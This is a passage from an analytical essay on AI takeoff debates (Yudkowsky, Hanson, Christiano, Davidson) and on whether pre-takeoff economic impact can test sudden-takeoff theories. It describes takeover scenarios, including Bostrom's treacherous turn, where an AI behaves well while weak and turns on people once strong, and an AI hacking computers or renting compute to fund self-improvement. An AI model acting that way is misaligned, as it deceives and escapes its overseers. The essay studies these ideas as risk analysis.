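# Economically useful AI before any takeoff, as a test of theories of sudden takeoff

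## The two views of takeoff and what a test between them needs

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability or below to AI far beyond human ability, together with the changes in the world that follow. Nobody has observed one, and writers on AI risk have argued since the 2000s about whether it would be sudden or the last stage of a long, gradual improvement. The question matters for safety because gradual improvement gives people weaker systems to practise on and time to correct mistakes. If takeoff is sudden, AI could also remain a minor part of the economy until shortly before it overwhelms everything else, whereas gradual improvement should change the economy a great deal before that point.

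Three people have been central to the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of the sudden takeoff view. Robin Hanson, an economist, opposed him in the AI Foom debate ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Paul Christiano, a researcher, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and was working at the Alignment Research Center on making AI systems serve human interests when Filan (2021) interviewed him about the dangers of advanced AI.

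### AGI, self-improvement and the threshold

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do about everything a human mind can do, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around New Year 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at least met that definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed, as did many others who worry about AI risk. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra pointed out that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use the term for something less capable, which lengthens the gap they appear to expect between AGI and superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

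Recursive self-improvement is AI making better AI, which makes better AI, with little or no human work. Scott Alexander's post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how this process could build up. A coding assistant might do 1% of the work of creating the next model. Better ones might do 5%, then 50%, and an AGI could by definition do all of it.

Alexander was explaining a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of Davidson's rough calculations shows why people expect the later stages to go quickly. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that by the time AGI arrives, a doubling is a hundred times harder and takes 4 million researcher-years. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer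 could run about 100 million copies of the new AGI on a fraction of the machines that trained it. If each copy does a human researcher's daily work, the first doubling takes about a month. Sceptics answer that the copies would spend much of that month waiting for training runs to finish and for factories to make chips.

Writers on advanced AI also disagree about whether self-improvement has a beginning. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, describes something close to one, a "crossover" after which most of the inputs to further progress come from the AI itself. Eric Drexler sees only a matter of degree. According to Matthew Barnett's survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Drexler argues that existing technology already helps produce better technology, and that the process ranges from a whole world working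 on a system to a single system working on itself alone.

In a discontinuity theory, the threshold is the level of ability at which the jump starts. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat log about Christiano's 2018 essay, Yudkowsky compares crossing it to the first nuclear reactor becoming critical. A reactor is critical when each splitting atom splits one other on average. Below that level the reaction dies out, and above it the reaction grows by itself. An hour before the first reactor became critical, it was almost critical but produced next to no power.

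For AI, the usual candidates for the threshold are the start of recursive self-improvement and true generality, meaning the ability to master almost any kind of task instead of only a trained range. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares do not commit to either. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that for all anyone knows a dozen factors could turn out to be the "missing piece". That may well be the honest position, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an observer cannot easily tell whether AI has passed a threshold they have not identified.

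### A jump or a climb

On the discontinuity view, takeoff is a sudden jump, so the AI just before it has far less effect than the AI just after. The best short argument for this view is that the effects of intelligence need not grow in proportion to its ingredients. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the biological machinery of a human brain, yet they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains proved general enough for metallurgy and nuclear physics as well. Yudkowsky infers that a small design change can make a system capable in many new domains at once, and that AI developers may find such a change before their weaker systems have spread through the economy. Recursive self-improvement would then widen the gap further.

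On the gradualist view, weaker AI will already have transformed the world before the most powerful AI arrives. The argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. Christiano answers the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. A trait that isn't being selected for can jump as a side effect of other changes, but AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve much more smoothly.

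Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the first premise. He says there will always be some precursor to point to afterwards, though it will often be irrelevant. He rejects the second premise, using the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. By his account, AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. So the two sides disagree about how much of the effect comes from having most of the technology.

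The history of technology gives gradualists some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. It judges large discontinuities to be extremely rare across all technologies and finds no persuasive argument that one is more likely with AGI than with other technologies. It still calls the question open, which is right, since human evolution is only one case and ordinary inventions are a doubtful guide to an invention that can do research.

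Hanson is also a critic of the jump, but for a different reason. According to Barnett, he thought that no single AI project, or small set of projects, would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He did not expect the change to be slow, though, and argued in one paper that growth driven by machine intelligence could double the economy within months.

### Why "slow" and "fast" mislead

Older texts call the jump a "fast" or "hard" takeoff and the climb a "slow" or "soft" one. The words suggest a difference in duration, which is what some authors meant. Bostrom measured takeoff by the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence: minutes, hours or days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades. In 2018, Christiano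 instead defined "slow" by the order in which slower and faster doublings of world output (the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year) would come.

Davidson's forecast shows that the definitions of "slow" and "fast" takeoff conflict. He expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with superintelligence following within a year. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, and by his definition that last step is moderate. In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the forecast counts as "slow" because weaker systems do so much before the strongest ones arrive. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes speed, which is how quickly AI improves, from continuity, which is whether it improves smoothly or in jumps. By these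 definitions, a very fast takeoff can be perfectly smooth.

For a test, the more important difference between the two views is how much AI affects the world before the most powerful AI arrives, which the word "slow" obscures. Suppose each view's curve of AI's effect on the world is plotted, with the two lined up on that arrival date. A few years earlier, the discontinuity curve is still near zero, while on the gradualist view AI is already at work across the economy. The "slow" curve is therefore higher all the way up to the jump. Alexander drew such a graph and admitted in a footnote that the result might depend on where he had placed the jump. That doesn't undermine his broader point that, if there is a jump somewhere along the path, developers who have had AI help all along will reach it sooner.

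Yudkowsky called this way of presenting the matter disingenuous. He objected that the date on which superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed, and that people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from the present. He had a point about the dates, at least for the people he was arguing with. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, weakly expects the opposite in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), because in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI helps to build the next. But Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with the claim that, in a gradual takeoff, AI affects the world further ahead of superintelligence. That claim makes the economy before takeoff look like a place to test the two views.

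### What would count as a test

Pre-takeoff impact is the economic effect of AI before any takeoff, whether measured by revenue, spending, productivity or world output. Christiano has offered to test his view against Yudkowsky's by how much money AI earns. Scoring such a test requires knowing what, if anything, each view implied about the result before it was observed.

A theory forbids an observation if the two cannot both be true, and disfavours it if the theory makes the observation less likely than it would otherwise be. A theory allows an observation if it leaves room for it without lowering its probability, and is silent if it has no bearing on the observation. An observation counts against a theory only if the theory forbade or disfavoured it.

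How much an observation should count against a view depends on how probable each view made it. Suppose one weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, another gives 20%, and it rains. Rain was four times as probable on the first forecast as on the second. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and the odds between the two views should shift by that factor. A listener who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favour the first by 4 to 1, while one who had favoured the second by 10 to 1 should still favour the second, but only by 10 to 4. If the second forecaster had ruled out rain, the rain would have refuted her forecast, and if she had forecast only temperatures, it would have been no evidence for or against her.

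Davidson gave such an estimate for the argument from human evolution. He judged that even a strengthened form of it was evidence he would be two or three times as likely to see if some new technique could make AI improve vastly faster within a few months than if none could. That would double or triple the odds that such a technique exists, but would raise the probability only slightly if it started very low.

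A theory that allowed an observation can still become less credible relative to a rival that had made it highly probable. Suppose it rains on half the days at a certain time of year, and one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain while another gives 80%. If it rains, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 1.6. The second earned credit by making a riskier forecast, though the first made no mistake. Useful AI could therefore make the gradualist view more credible without refuting anything its opponents said.

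A theory is also easy to confuse with the other views of the person who holds it. Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth until the end partly because he thought regulators and bureaucracies would keep AI out of much of the economy. He could be wrong about bureaucracies and still be right about thresholds. And since almost any outcome can look compatible with a theory in hindsight, a test must rely on what each side said before the outcome was known.

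The discontinuity view is also difficult to test because its central prediction is conditional, of the form "once X happens, Y follows quickly". An engineer might warn that once a certain dam breaks, the valley below will flood within an hour. If the dam holds and the valley stays dry for ten years, that doesn't test his warning, because ten dry years are equally probable whether the flood would take an hour or a week. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the odds don't change. The ten years can still test his other claims. If he also said that the wall would show no cracks before it broke, a crack counts against that claim. If he said the dam would break within five years, he was wrong about the date.

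The sudden-takeoff view predicts a jump once AI crosses a threshold. Years in which AI earns money without crossing the threshold don't test that prediction. They can test claims about what happens before the crossing, such as the claim that AI below the threshold will matter little to the economy. Someone could reject that claim and still believe in a sharp threshold. What the writers on sudden takeoff believed can be checked in what they wrote. But defenders of the prediction can fairly set aside the years before the crossing only if they can recognise the crossing. If nobody says beforehand what it would look like, a defender can answer any evidence by saying that AI hasn't crossed the threshold yet.

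A test between these two views also leaves out a third, that there will be no takeoff at all. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI hold this view, and expect AI that automates scientific research to speed it up modestly or only keep it going at its old pace. Profitable AI without a jump fits this view too, so evidence against the discontinuity view is not necessarily evidence for a gradual takeoff.

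Two questions remain to be checked against the record from 2008 to December 2026. The first is whether the discontinuity view predicted that AI would have little impact before takeoff. The second is whether the arrival of useful AI is evidence against that view or only postpones the point at which the view applies.

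## 2008 to 2014: what the first discontinuity writers said about AI before the jump

Texts older than Christiano's 2018 essay are the best starting point for finding out whether the discontinuity view predicted that AI would have little impact before the jump. The main one is a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with some of their comments. The two argued mostly about whether a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind, so their remarks on what AI would be good for in the meantime are scattered through posts on other subjects. Most of these remarks are compatible with useful AI before the jump, though Yudkowsky ruled out one kind of AI economy.

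Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Six days later he said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In the printed comments, Yudkowsky objected only to getting credit for the idea, which he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good.

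### The nuclear pile

In 2008, Yudkowsky was already comparing the threshold to the first nuclear reactor. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he described how Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 from uranium and graphite. He also explained the multiplication factor, k, which determines whether the reactor becomes critical. It is the average number of neutrons released by one splitting atom that go on to split another.

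One neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. If k is below 1, the series adds up to 1/(1−k), which is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. At k = 1.001 each generation is 0.1% larger than the last, so after 10,000 generations the count has grown about 22,000-fold. Fermi's first critical reaction had a k of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off. He kept it going for 28 minutes, so it doubled fourteen times and grew about 16,000-fold.

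In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky replaced neutrons with an AI's self-improvements, so k became the average number of further improvements that each one triggers. Even if programmers raised k slowly and steadily, as the physicists did by adding material to the pile, the AI's ability would leap once k passed 1. Yudkowsky also noted that the pile took years to build and that the small group building it issued few press releases. He concluded that people could not rely on being warned of AI far in advance. The lack of warning fits a quiet project better than a booming industry, but the argument leaves open what AI would earn before the leap.

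However, the pile was active even below the threshold. Each time Fermi had the control rod drawn further out, the radiation rose and settled at a higher level. At 11:30 in the morning, while the pile was still short of critical, a radiation detector triggered an emergency rod that shut it down. If AI behaved in the same way, it would speed up research well before it could improve without help. At k = 0.9, every improvement that humans made would lead to nine more, so AI would advance ten times as far as it would through human work alone, and people would surely notice.

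How much of this the world sees depends on how long AI stays near the threshold. Suppose k rises evenly from 0 to 1 over ten years. The multiplier reaches 2 after five years and 10 after nine, and it passes 100 only about five weeks before the end. If k climbs quickly to 0.9 and stays there for a decade, the world gets ten years of research at ten times the human pace. If a single design change takes k from 0.5 to 1.1, the multiplier never exceeds 2 before the jump. The pile analogy is compatible with all three cases. It also gives no way to work out how much intelligence the critical mass would require, a question a reader raised in a comment on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Recursion, Magic*.

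The pile analogy also has no direct implication for how much money AI can make, because k measures only how far improvements lead to further improvements. A program that ranks search results can earn a fortune with a k of zero. The analogy implies that AI will barely affect the economy before the threshold only if we also assume that systems below it are not much good at anything people will pay for. Yudkowsky believed something like this about general AI, but it could be wrong even if the threshold is real.

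Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. A nuclear pile repeats the same reaction, but an AI has to find a new improvement each time, so he did not expect its growth to be as smooth or as easy to calculate.

### "Flatline or foom"

The pile shows that a threshold is possible. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI was likely to have one. Evolution had put roughly constant pressure on brains, and brains that hardly changed had produced exponential growth in technology. An AI that rewrote itself would use its work to improve the mind doing that work. He thought this loop should either die out or explode, and that progress at a pace familiar to humans would require an improbably exact balance.

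Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with bonds. An investor who spends the interest on a bond gains the same amount every year, so total gains are y = mt. One who reinvests it earns interest on interest, so dy/dt = my, and wealth grows exponentially. Computing power was already growing exponentially, roughly as y = e^t, while the researchers' brains stayed the same. If the researchers ran on the computers they were improving, their speed would depend on the level of computing, y, instead of on time, t. The growth equation would change from dy/dt = e^t to dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at a finite time, C. Yudkowsky didn't believe growth would become infinite, but he took the equation as a reason to expect a much steeper curve than the present one.

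Some of Yudkowsky's examples of loops that die out are ordinary software. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to its own code, but it gets a single boost of perhaps 50% and then never improves again. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped making progress. So his theory allowed from the start for software that does useful work, and even improves itself a little, without taking off.

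In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky used the same distinction against a commenter who said the loop had already closed because chip engineers design chips with computers. He asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed machines from 2018. A small change would mean the computers were only helpful tools, while a tremendous one would mean the loop was strong. Hanson replied that he didn't know where a small effect ends and a tremendous one begins. The test still has this weakness, which matters more once AI does part of AI research.

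There are good objections to the claim that the loop must flatline or explode. One reader of *Hard Takeoff*, the post that followed, pointed out that the equation dy/dt = my has no special value of m that separates slow from fast. At 2% a year, a system doubles about every 35 years and neither stalls nor explodes. Yudkowsky's main defence was that the timescales humans care about cover a narrow range. A fast processor of the time performed about 10^15 operations one after another in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason for an AI's growth to fall between those two numbers. But the AI's dependence on humans is a reason, at least early on. A commenter called Phil wrote that humans would do all the initial work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and that it would depend on the human economy for parts for some time after that.

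Hanson compared the argument for a sudden takeoff to a bad business plan. An entrepreneur studies every possible demand curve for a product, finds that nearly all of them either fizzle or explode, and asks for a million dollars because an explosion would bring in billions. Investors reject such plans because very few ventures explode, however many of the possible curves do. Yudkowsky answered that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do take off, but he agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not. I think Hanson made the stronger case about how probable a sudden takeoff is. Neither side's argument depended on how much money AI would make before a takeoff.

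### What Yudkowsky allowed and ruled out

*Hard Takeoff* contains a rare direct remark about an AI's income. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It might then break into poorly defended computers on the internet, or it might find "an application for which there is effectively unlimited demand", rent a huge amount of computing power, and use half of it to pay the bills. The other half could be enough to carry it over the threshold into a hard takeoff.

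This passage clearly allows for a profitable AI before the jump, and makes the profit one possible cause of the jump. But it describes a single AI with a lucky break, and Yudkowsky gave no hint of how long the profitable period might last. Reading it as a forecast of a large AI industry would be a stretch.

The next day he listed the courses of events that his analysis did and did not permit.

| Course of events | Yudkowsky's verdict, 3 December 2008 |
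|---|---|
| Programmers with little insight build an AI that is duller than they are but much faster, and it improves itself all the way to superintelligence | Allowed, and his main fear |
| Programmers with deep insight build an AI that can change itself in provably safe ways | Allowed, and the only route he saw to a safe AI |
| Programmers push an AI that is poor at improving itself up to average human ability, fairly smoothly | Allowed but less likely; would count against him "to some degree" |
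| A self-improving AI climbs to the level of a very smart human and stops there | Ruled out |
| Programmers push an AI smoothly to the level of a very smart human and somewhat beyond, and no explosion follows | Ruled out |
| Many specialised AIs, each as good as a human in its own field, trade knowledge and skills and improve together as an economy | Ruled out |

The third row matters most for pre-takeoff impact. Yudkowsky described this AI as performing a number of tasks very well, and anything that rose smoothly to average human ability would be worth a great deal to employers before it got there. By the terms set out earlier, his view made this outcome unlikely but not impossible. Because he said so in advance, this is one of the few places in the debate where an observer can check his view against what happened.

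The last row was his guess at what Hanson expected, and he warned that it might be wrong. He objected that any one human skill draws on the whole mind. He compared an AI with humanlike ability in a single field to a world economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He made an exception for programs such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which beat humans by inhuman means. But he did not think an AI could easily do biology research at a human level unless its mind could also learn many other jobs.

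This is the closest the 2008 posts quoted here come to ruling out a large economic effect. If no AI can replace a human in one job until it can learn many, then AI will take over little skilled work before it is quite general. But Yudkowsky ruled out a particular arrangement, in which many narrow AIs are only collectively as able as a person. A single general system that companies rented for all sorts of work would not fit that description and would be closer to the third row.

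In a comment on 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky also mentioned an idea he shared with the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman, that general AI "mostly doesn't work" until all of its parts are in place, and then goes through something like the change from chimpanzee to human. Someone who believes this should expect a half-finished general AI to earn little. So the premise missing from the pile analogy was already part of Yudkowsky's thinking, though he mentioned it in passing and drew no economic conclusion from it there.

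How much useful work AI could do before the jump also depends on how capable an AI must be to start it. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He guessed this would happen at about the point where an AI could handle whatever humans handle. On 11 December he described a mind that could write such a textbook, slightly beyond human ability, as an upper bound on the threshold, and said an AI could probably improve itself strongly "considerably before" that.

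Phil had already pointed out that if the explosion waited until an AI could rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. He was right, and they might also have years or decades of useful products. An AI that passed Yudkowsky's upper bound without a jump would be evidence against his 2008 theory. That makes it easier to test than the later version, in which any of a dozen factors might be the one still missing.

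### "Weak and unnoticed"

Ten years before Christiano's essay, Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky the idea that AI would make no visible mark before the jump. Summing up on 7 December 2008, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky expected a single AI to grow within a few weeks from "weak and unnoticed" to strong enough to take over the world, without ever being visible while still weak enough for others to destroy.

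Yudkowsky quoted the first part of this the next day. He complained only that "a week" sounds short to humans, when a processor can do so much in that time, and did not dispute "unnoticed". On 10 December Hanson described the claim again, as growth from "unimportant" to world-conquering in roughly a week, and estimated that this would require more than twenty orders of magnitude. This time Yudkowsky corrected him. He expected people to spend "some number of years" pushing the AI up to a critical point. From there it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, and by more afterwards.

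Hanson's summary was therefore fair, but it covered less than it may seem to. It was about one AI, which could go unnoticed among many profitable ones, just as investors overlook most start-ups in a boom. The years of work that Yudkowsky had in mind could have brought growing sales or none at all, and his failure to object to a word is weak evidence about which he expected.

He was also unwilling to give numbers. Early in the debate he admitted that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to make quantitative predictions. He said that progress should speed up at a certain point, but not by how much, and that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Nobody can test these claims against revenue figures. His caution may have been sensible, but this is a real weakness in a theory about what would be the most important event in economic history.

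### Hanson's shared gains

Hanson expected useful AI to spread through the economy as it improved. He thought an AI's architecture, its basic design, mattered less than its content, the mass of knowledge and small features that the design holds. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights that build up in a large community of makers and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do. Yet his team never came close to displacing an industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

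Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because better computer tools made the team only slightly better at inventing the next ones. His reply is consistent with his theory, and again treats a valuable technology below the threshold as unsurprising.

Hanson pictured AI being built by a large community of developers who had real customers, worked to common standards and shared much of their content. Even if the whole AI sector grew very quickly, trade between firms and leaks of information would keep any one firm from getting far ahead of the rest. An exception would require a dense run of deep insights, and he had seen no sign of one in AI research. Even twenty such insights, each making a system twice as effective and so able to find the next, would multiply its power by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

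Yudkowsky pointed out that AI developers in 2008 might reuse a database of examples but almost never bought learned knowledge from one another, because each system stored it in its own form. He expected this incompatibility to keep improvements inside the system that made them. Hanson thought the lack of sharing reflected the habits of academics, who are rewarded more for papers than for working products, and he expected commercial developers to try much harder to share.

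*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, with each invention building on the last, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the railway. That is accurate about how he thought progress accumulates, but it could mislead a reader about the pace. Hanson thought past trends made it worth watching for a transition, sometime in the next century, that would last several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. He also thought software copies of human brains would probably come before hand-coded AI.

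Hanson made the riskier forecast about AI's impact before takeoff. He described an AI industry with many firms, many customers and shared technology, while Yudkowsky treated one version of such an industry as impossible and said little about others. If such an industry appeared, it would be evidence for Hanson's view of how AI's benefits spread, but much weaker evidence about whether a threshold still lay ahead.

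### From Salamon to Bostrom

Later writers in the same tradition put the threshold in similar places. Salamon (2011), of Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, held that the feedback loop may start once an AI is better at designing AI than the programmers who built it. She judged the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff to be small but "non-negligible". Her claim is about how fast AI would improve after the threshold, not how much it would earn before it. But an AI almost as good at designing AI as its own programmers would be a valuable product, so a threshold this high leaves plenty of room for economically useful AI before takeoff.

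The volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky also includes Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In it he identified the main issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more thinking power an AI gets when it uses the thinking power it has to improve itself. He discussed evidence from human evolution, computer chips and chess programs, and proposed that each side write down its growth curves and say which ones history had already ruled out. This was a step towards a proper test, but the return on reinvestment, like k, doesn't determine what AI earns before any takeoff, because a system can be worth billions to its customers and still be bad at improving itself.

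Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has the clearest picture of useful AI before AI becomes dangerous. It describes the AI already at work in 2014, from speech recognition to logistics planning, and its chapter on whether doom is the default outcome includes a story in which AI becomes far more widespread. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. He wrote that in a fast one people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late, but the book as a whole doesn't predict that AI will have no impact before then.

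The story introduces what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Over years and decades, AI systems become more capable and people find more practical uses for them. The systems drive trains, cars and military vehicles and run robots in factories and homes. Accidents happen, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic, but engineers find that smarter systems have fewer of them. By the time someone is ready to release a truly general AI, large and growing industries depend on the technology, and governments see it as vital to economic competition and national security. Everyone's experience suggests that smarter AI is safer, but that pattern does not hold for the final system.

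In this story, the usefulness of early AI makes the later danger harder to see. Bostrom presented it as a possibility, not a forecast that AI would be profitable, and he gave no figures for the size of the industry. Still, it shows that by 2014 a leading writer who expected an explosive takeoff thought this was compatible with decades of commercially successful AI.

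## Christiano's 2018 claim and the trouble with testing it by world output

Christiano (2018) turned the disagreement about takeoff into a claim about the economy in *Takeoff speeds*, posted on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. He thought the two sides disagreed less about what a superintelligent AI would do than about what the world would be like before anyone had one. He expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then, and he proposed using world output to test this.

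### What he attributed to the other side

In the fast-takeoff scenario Christiano described, less advanced AI could have "significant impacts", but these would be "nothing compared to the 'real' AGI". The first group to build the real AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. Economic growth jumps "from 3%/year to 3000%/year without stopping at 30%/year". An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year, in a little over two and a half years at 30%, and in less than eleven weeks at 3,000%.

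Christiano's wording of this view allows AI to have significant impacts before the jump and excludes only a period of growth between the ordinary rate and the explosive one. The popular version, in which AI has no impact until the jump, is a stronger claim. Under Christiano's wording, AI could already be a very large industry before the jump. In a world economy of $100 trillion, AI that added $300 billion of new output every year would raise growth from 3% to 3.3%.

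Christiano somewhat encouraged the popular version. He also described his opponents as imagining a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage, and as believing that something makes weak AI radically less useful. But he was describing other people's beliefs, and Yudkowsky rejected part of the account in 2021, saying he expected no period of 3,000% growth.

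### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

Christiano made the basic gradualist argument that the most powerful AI will probably be preceded by a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. He applied this to military power as well as economic growth, so the most powerful AI would arrive when "crazy stuff is already happening". He suggested that AI that could produce 50% growth would come before AI that could produce 100% growth, probably by years rather than months or decades.

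The step from "slightly worse" to "almost as useful" is the doubtful one. Chimpanzees are the obvious counterexample, and Christiano replies that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness. Evolution also selects for immediate advantage, so it did not prepare chimpanzees for science even if science would eventually have helped them. Christiano thought an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would look nothing like a chimpanzee and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in 2018.

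He also argued that the chimpanzee example can give only limited support to the theory that intelligence improves in jumps whatever the builder aims at. Let p be the probability that evolution's indifference to usefulness would produce a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, even if intelligence improves smoothly whenever someone aims at it. The probability of such a gap on the jump theory is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of jumps is at most 1/p. A reader who puts p at one in four should multiply the odds on jumps by no more than four. This limit is sound, but it will do little to reassure readers who already thought jumps likely or who put p very low.

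The essay also argues that if a company can raise some sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train one that could "merely radically transform the world". They would have earned six months of absurd profits. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, so he doubted that they would miss such an opportunity.

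But six months is much less time than his forecast about world output requires. If the required sum halves with every six months one goes back, then four years earlier it is 1/256 of the final cost. If the final system costs $100 billion to train, the transformation would have to start with systems that cost about $400 million. That may be true, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that half the money buys nearly the same benefits.

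Christiano answered the other arguments for a jump in much the same way:

| Proposed cause of a jump | Christiano's answer in 2018 |
|---|---|
| AGI depends on one missing insight, a "secret sauce" | Few technologies have worked like this, and past AI applications have depended little on single key insights |
| AI becomes able to learn anything once it crosses a universality threshold | If universality is so useful, designers will give up cost or speed to get it early, while their systems are still weak |
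| Powerful AI will spread at once, while current AI spreads slowly | AI of intermediate power will take an intermediate time to spread |
| AI will improve itself | AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it |

All four answers put something weaker before the final system, but the dispute depends on how long before, and none of them establishes that. The nuclear pile in Chicago, for example, was nearly critical only an hour before it became critical. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to the pattern he relied on. He said he would find the case for a jump persuasive if its arguments were as strong as those for expecting a sudden change from nuclear weapons. He also asked people who expected a jump for historical examples, since he didn't feel he understood their reasons. At the time, he gave a fast takeoff, by his own definition,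 a 30% chance.

### Four years before one

To make the claim testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff to mean that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling will likewise come before a two-year doubling. An economy that doubles in T years grows at an average annual rate of 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Time for world output to double | Average growth per year |
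|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The definition requires the economy to spend time at intermediate growth rates. One year of 30% growth after three ordinary years raises output by only 42% in total, which falls short of doubling. But a sudden jump can meet the four-year condition alone. Three years at 3% followed by one year at 83% double output, so if the economy then doubled in the fifth year, the takeoff would count as slow, though few people would call it gradual. The eight-year condition excludes this case, because output would have grown by only about 27% in the eight years before the jump. Later discussions usually quote only the four-year condition, which makes the gradualist forecast look easier to satisfy than it was.

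Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) restates Christiano's idea as a ratio between one doubling time and the next. Davidson calls a ratio of 4, such as a fall from eight years to two, fast, and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In the historical series he used, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and every doubling since has had a ratio below 2. AI Impacts looked for faster precedents and found only one plausible case above 4, around the invention of agriculture. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and thought there was more than a 20% chance of one above 8.

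A definition based on output is useful because governments already measure output, it reflects every use of AI at once, and nobody has to decide which system counts as AGI. But output can stay nearly flat in a takeoff that gradualists would call gradual, and it can double on the predicted schedule in one that goes as badly as their opponents fear.

### Growth that shows only near the end

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* (2023) divides economic output into what AI produces and what everything else produces. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects the total until it is nearly as large as the rest. AI's abilities could then develop slowly while output appears to jump. The post says that a slow takeoff might show up in output earlier, but that it is hard to draw a plausible curve in which it does.

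Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the last few years look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
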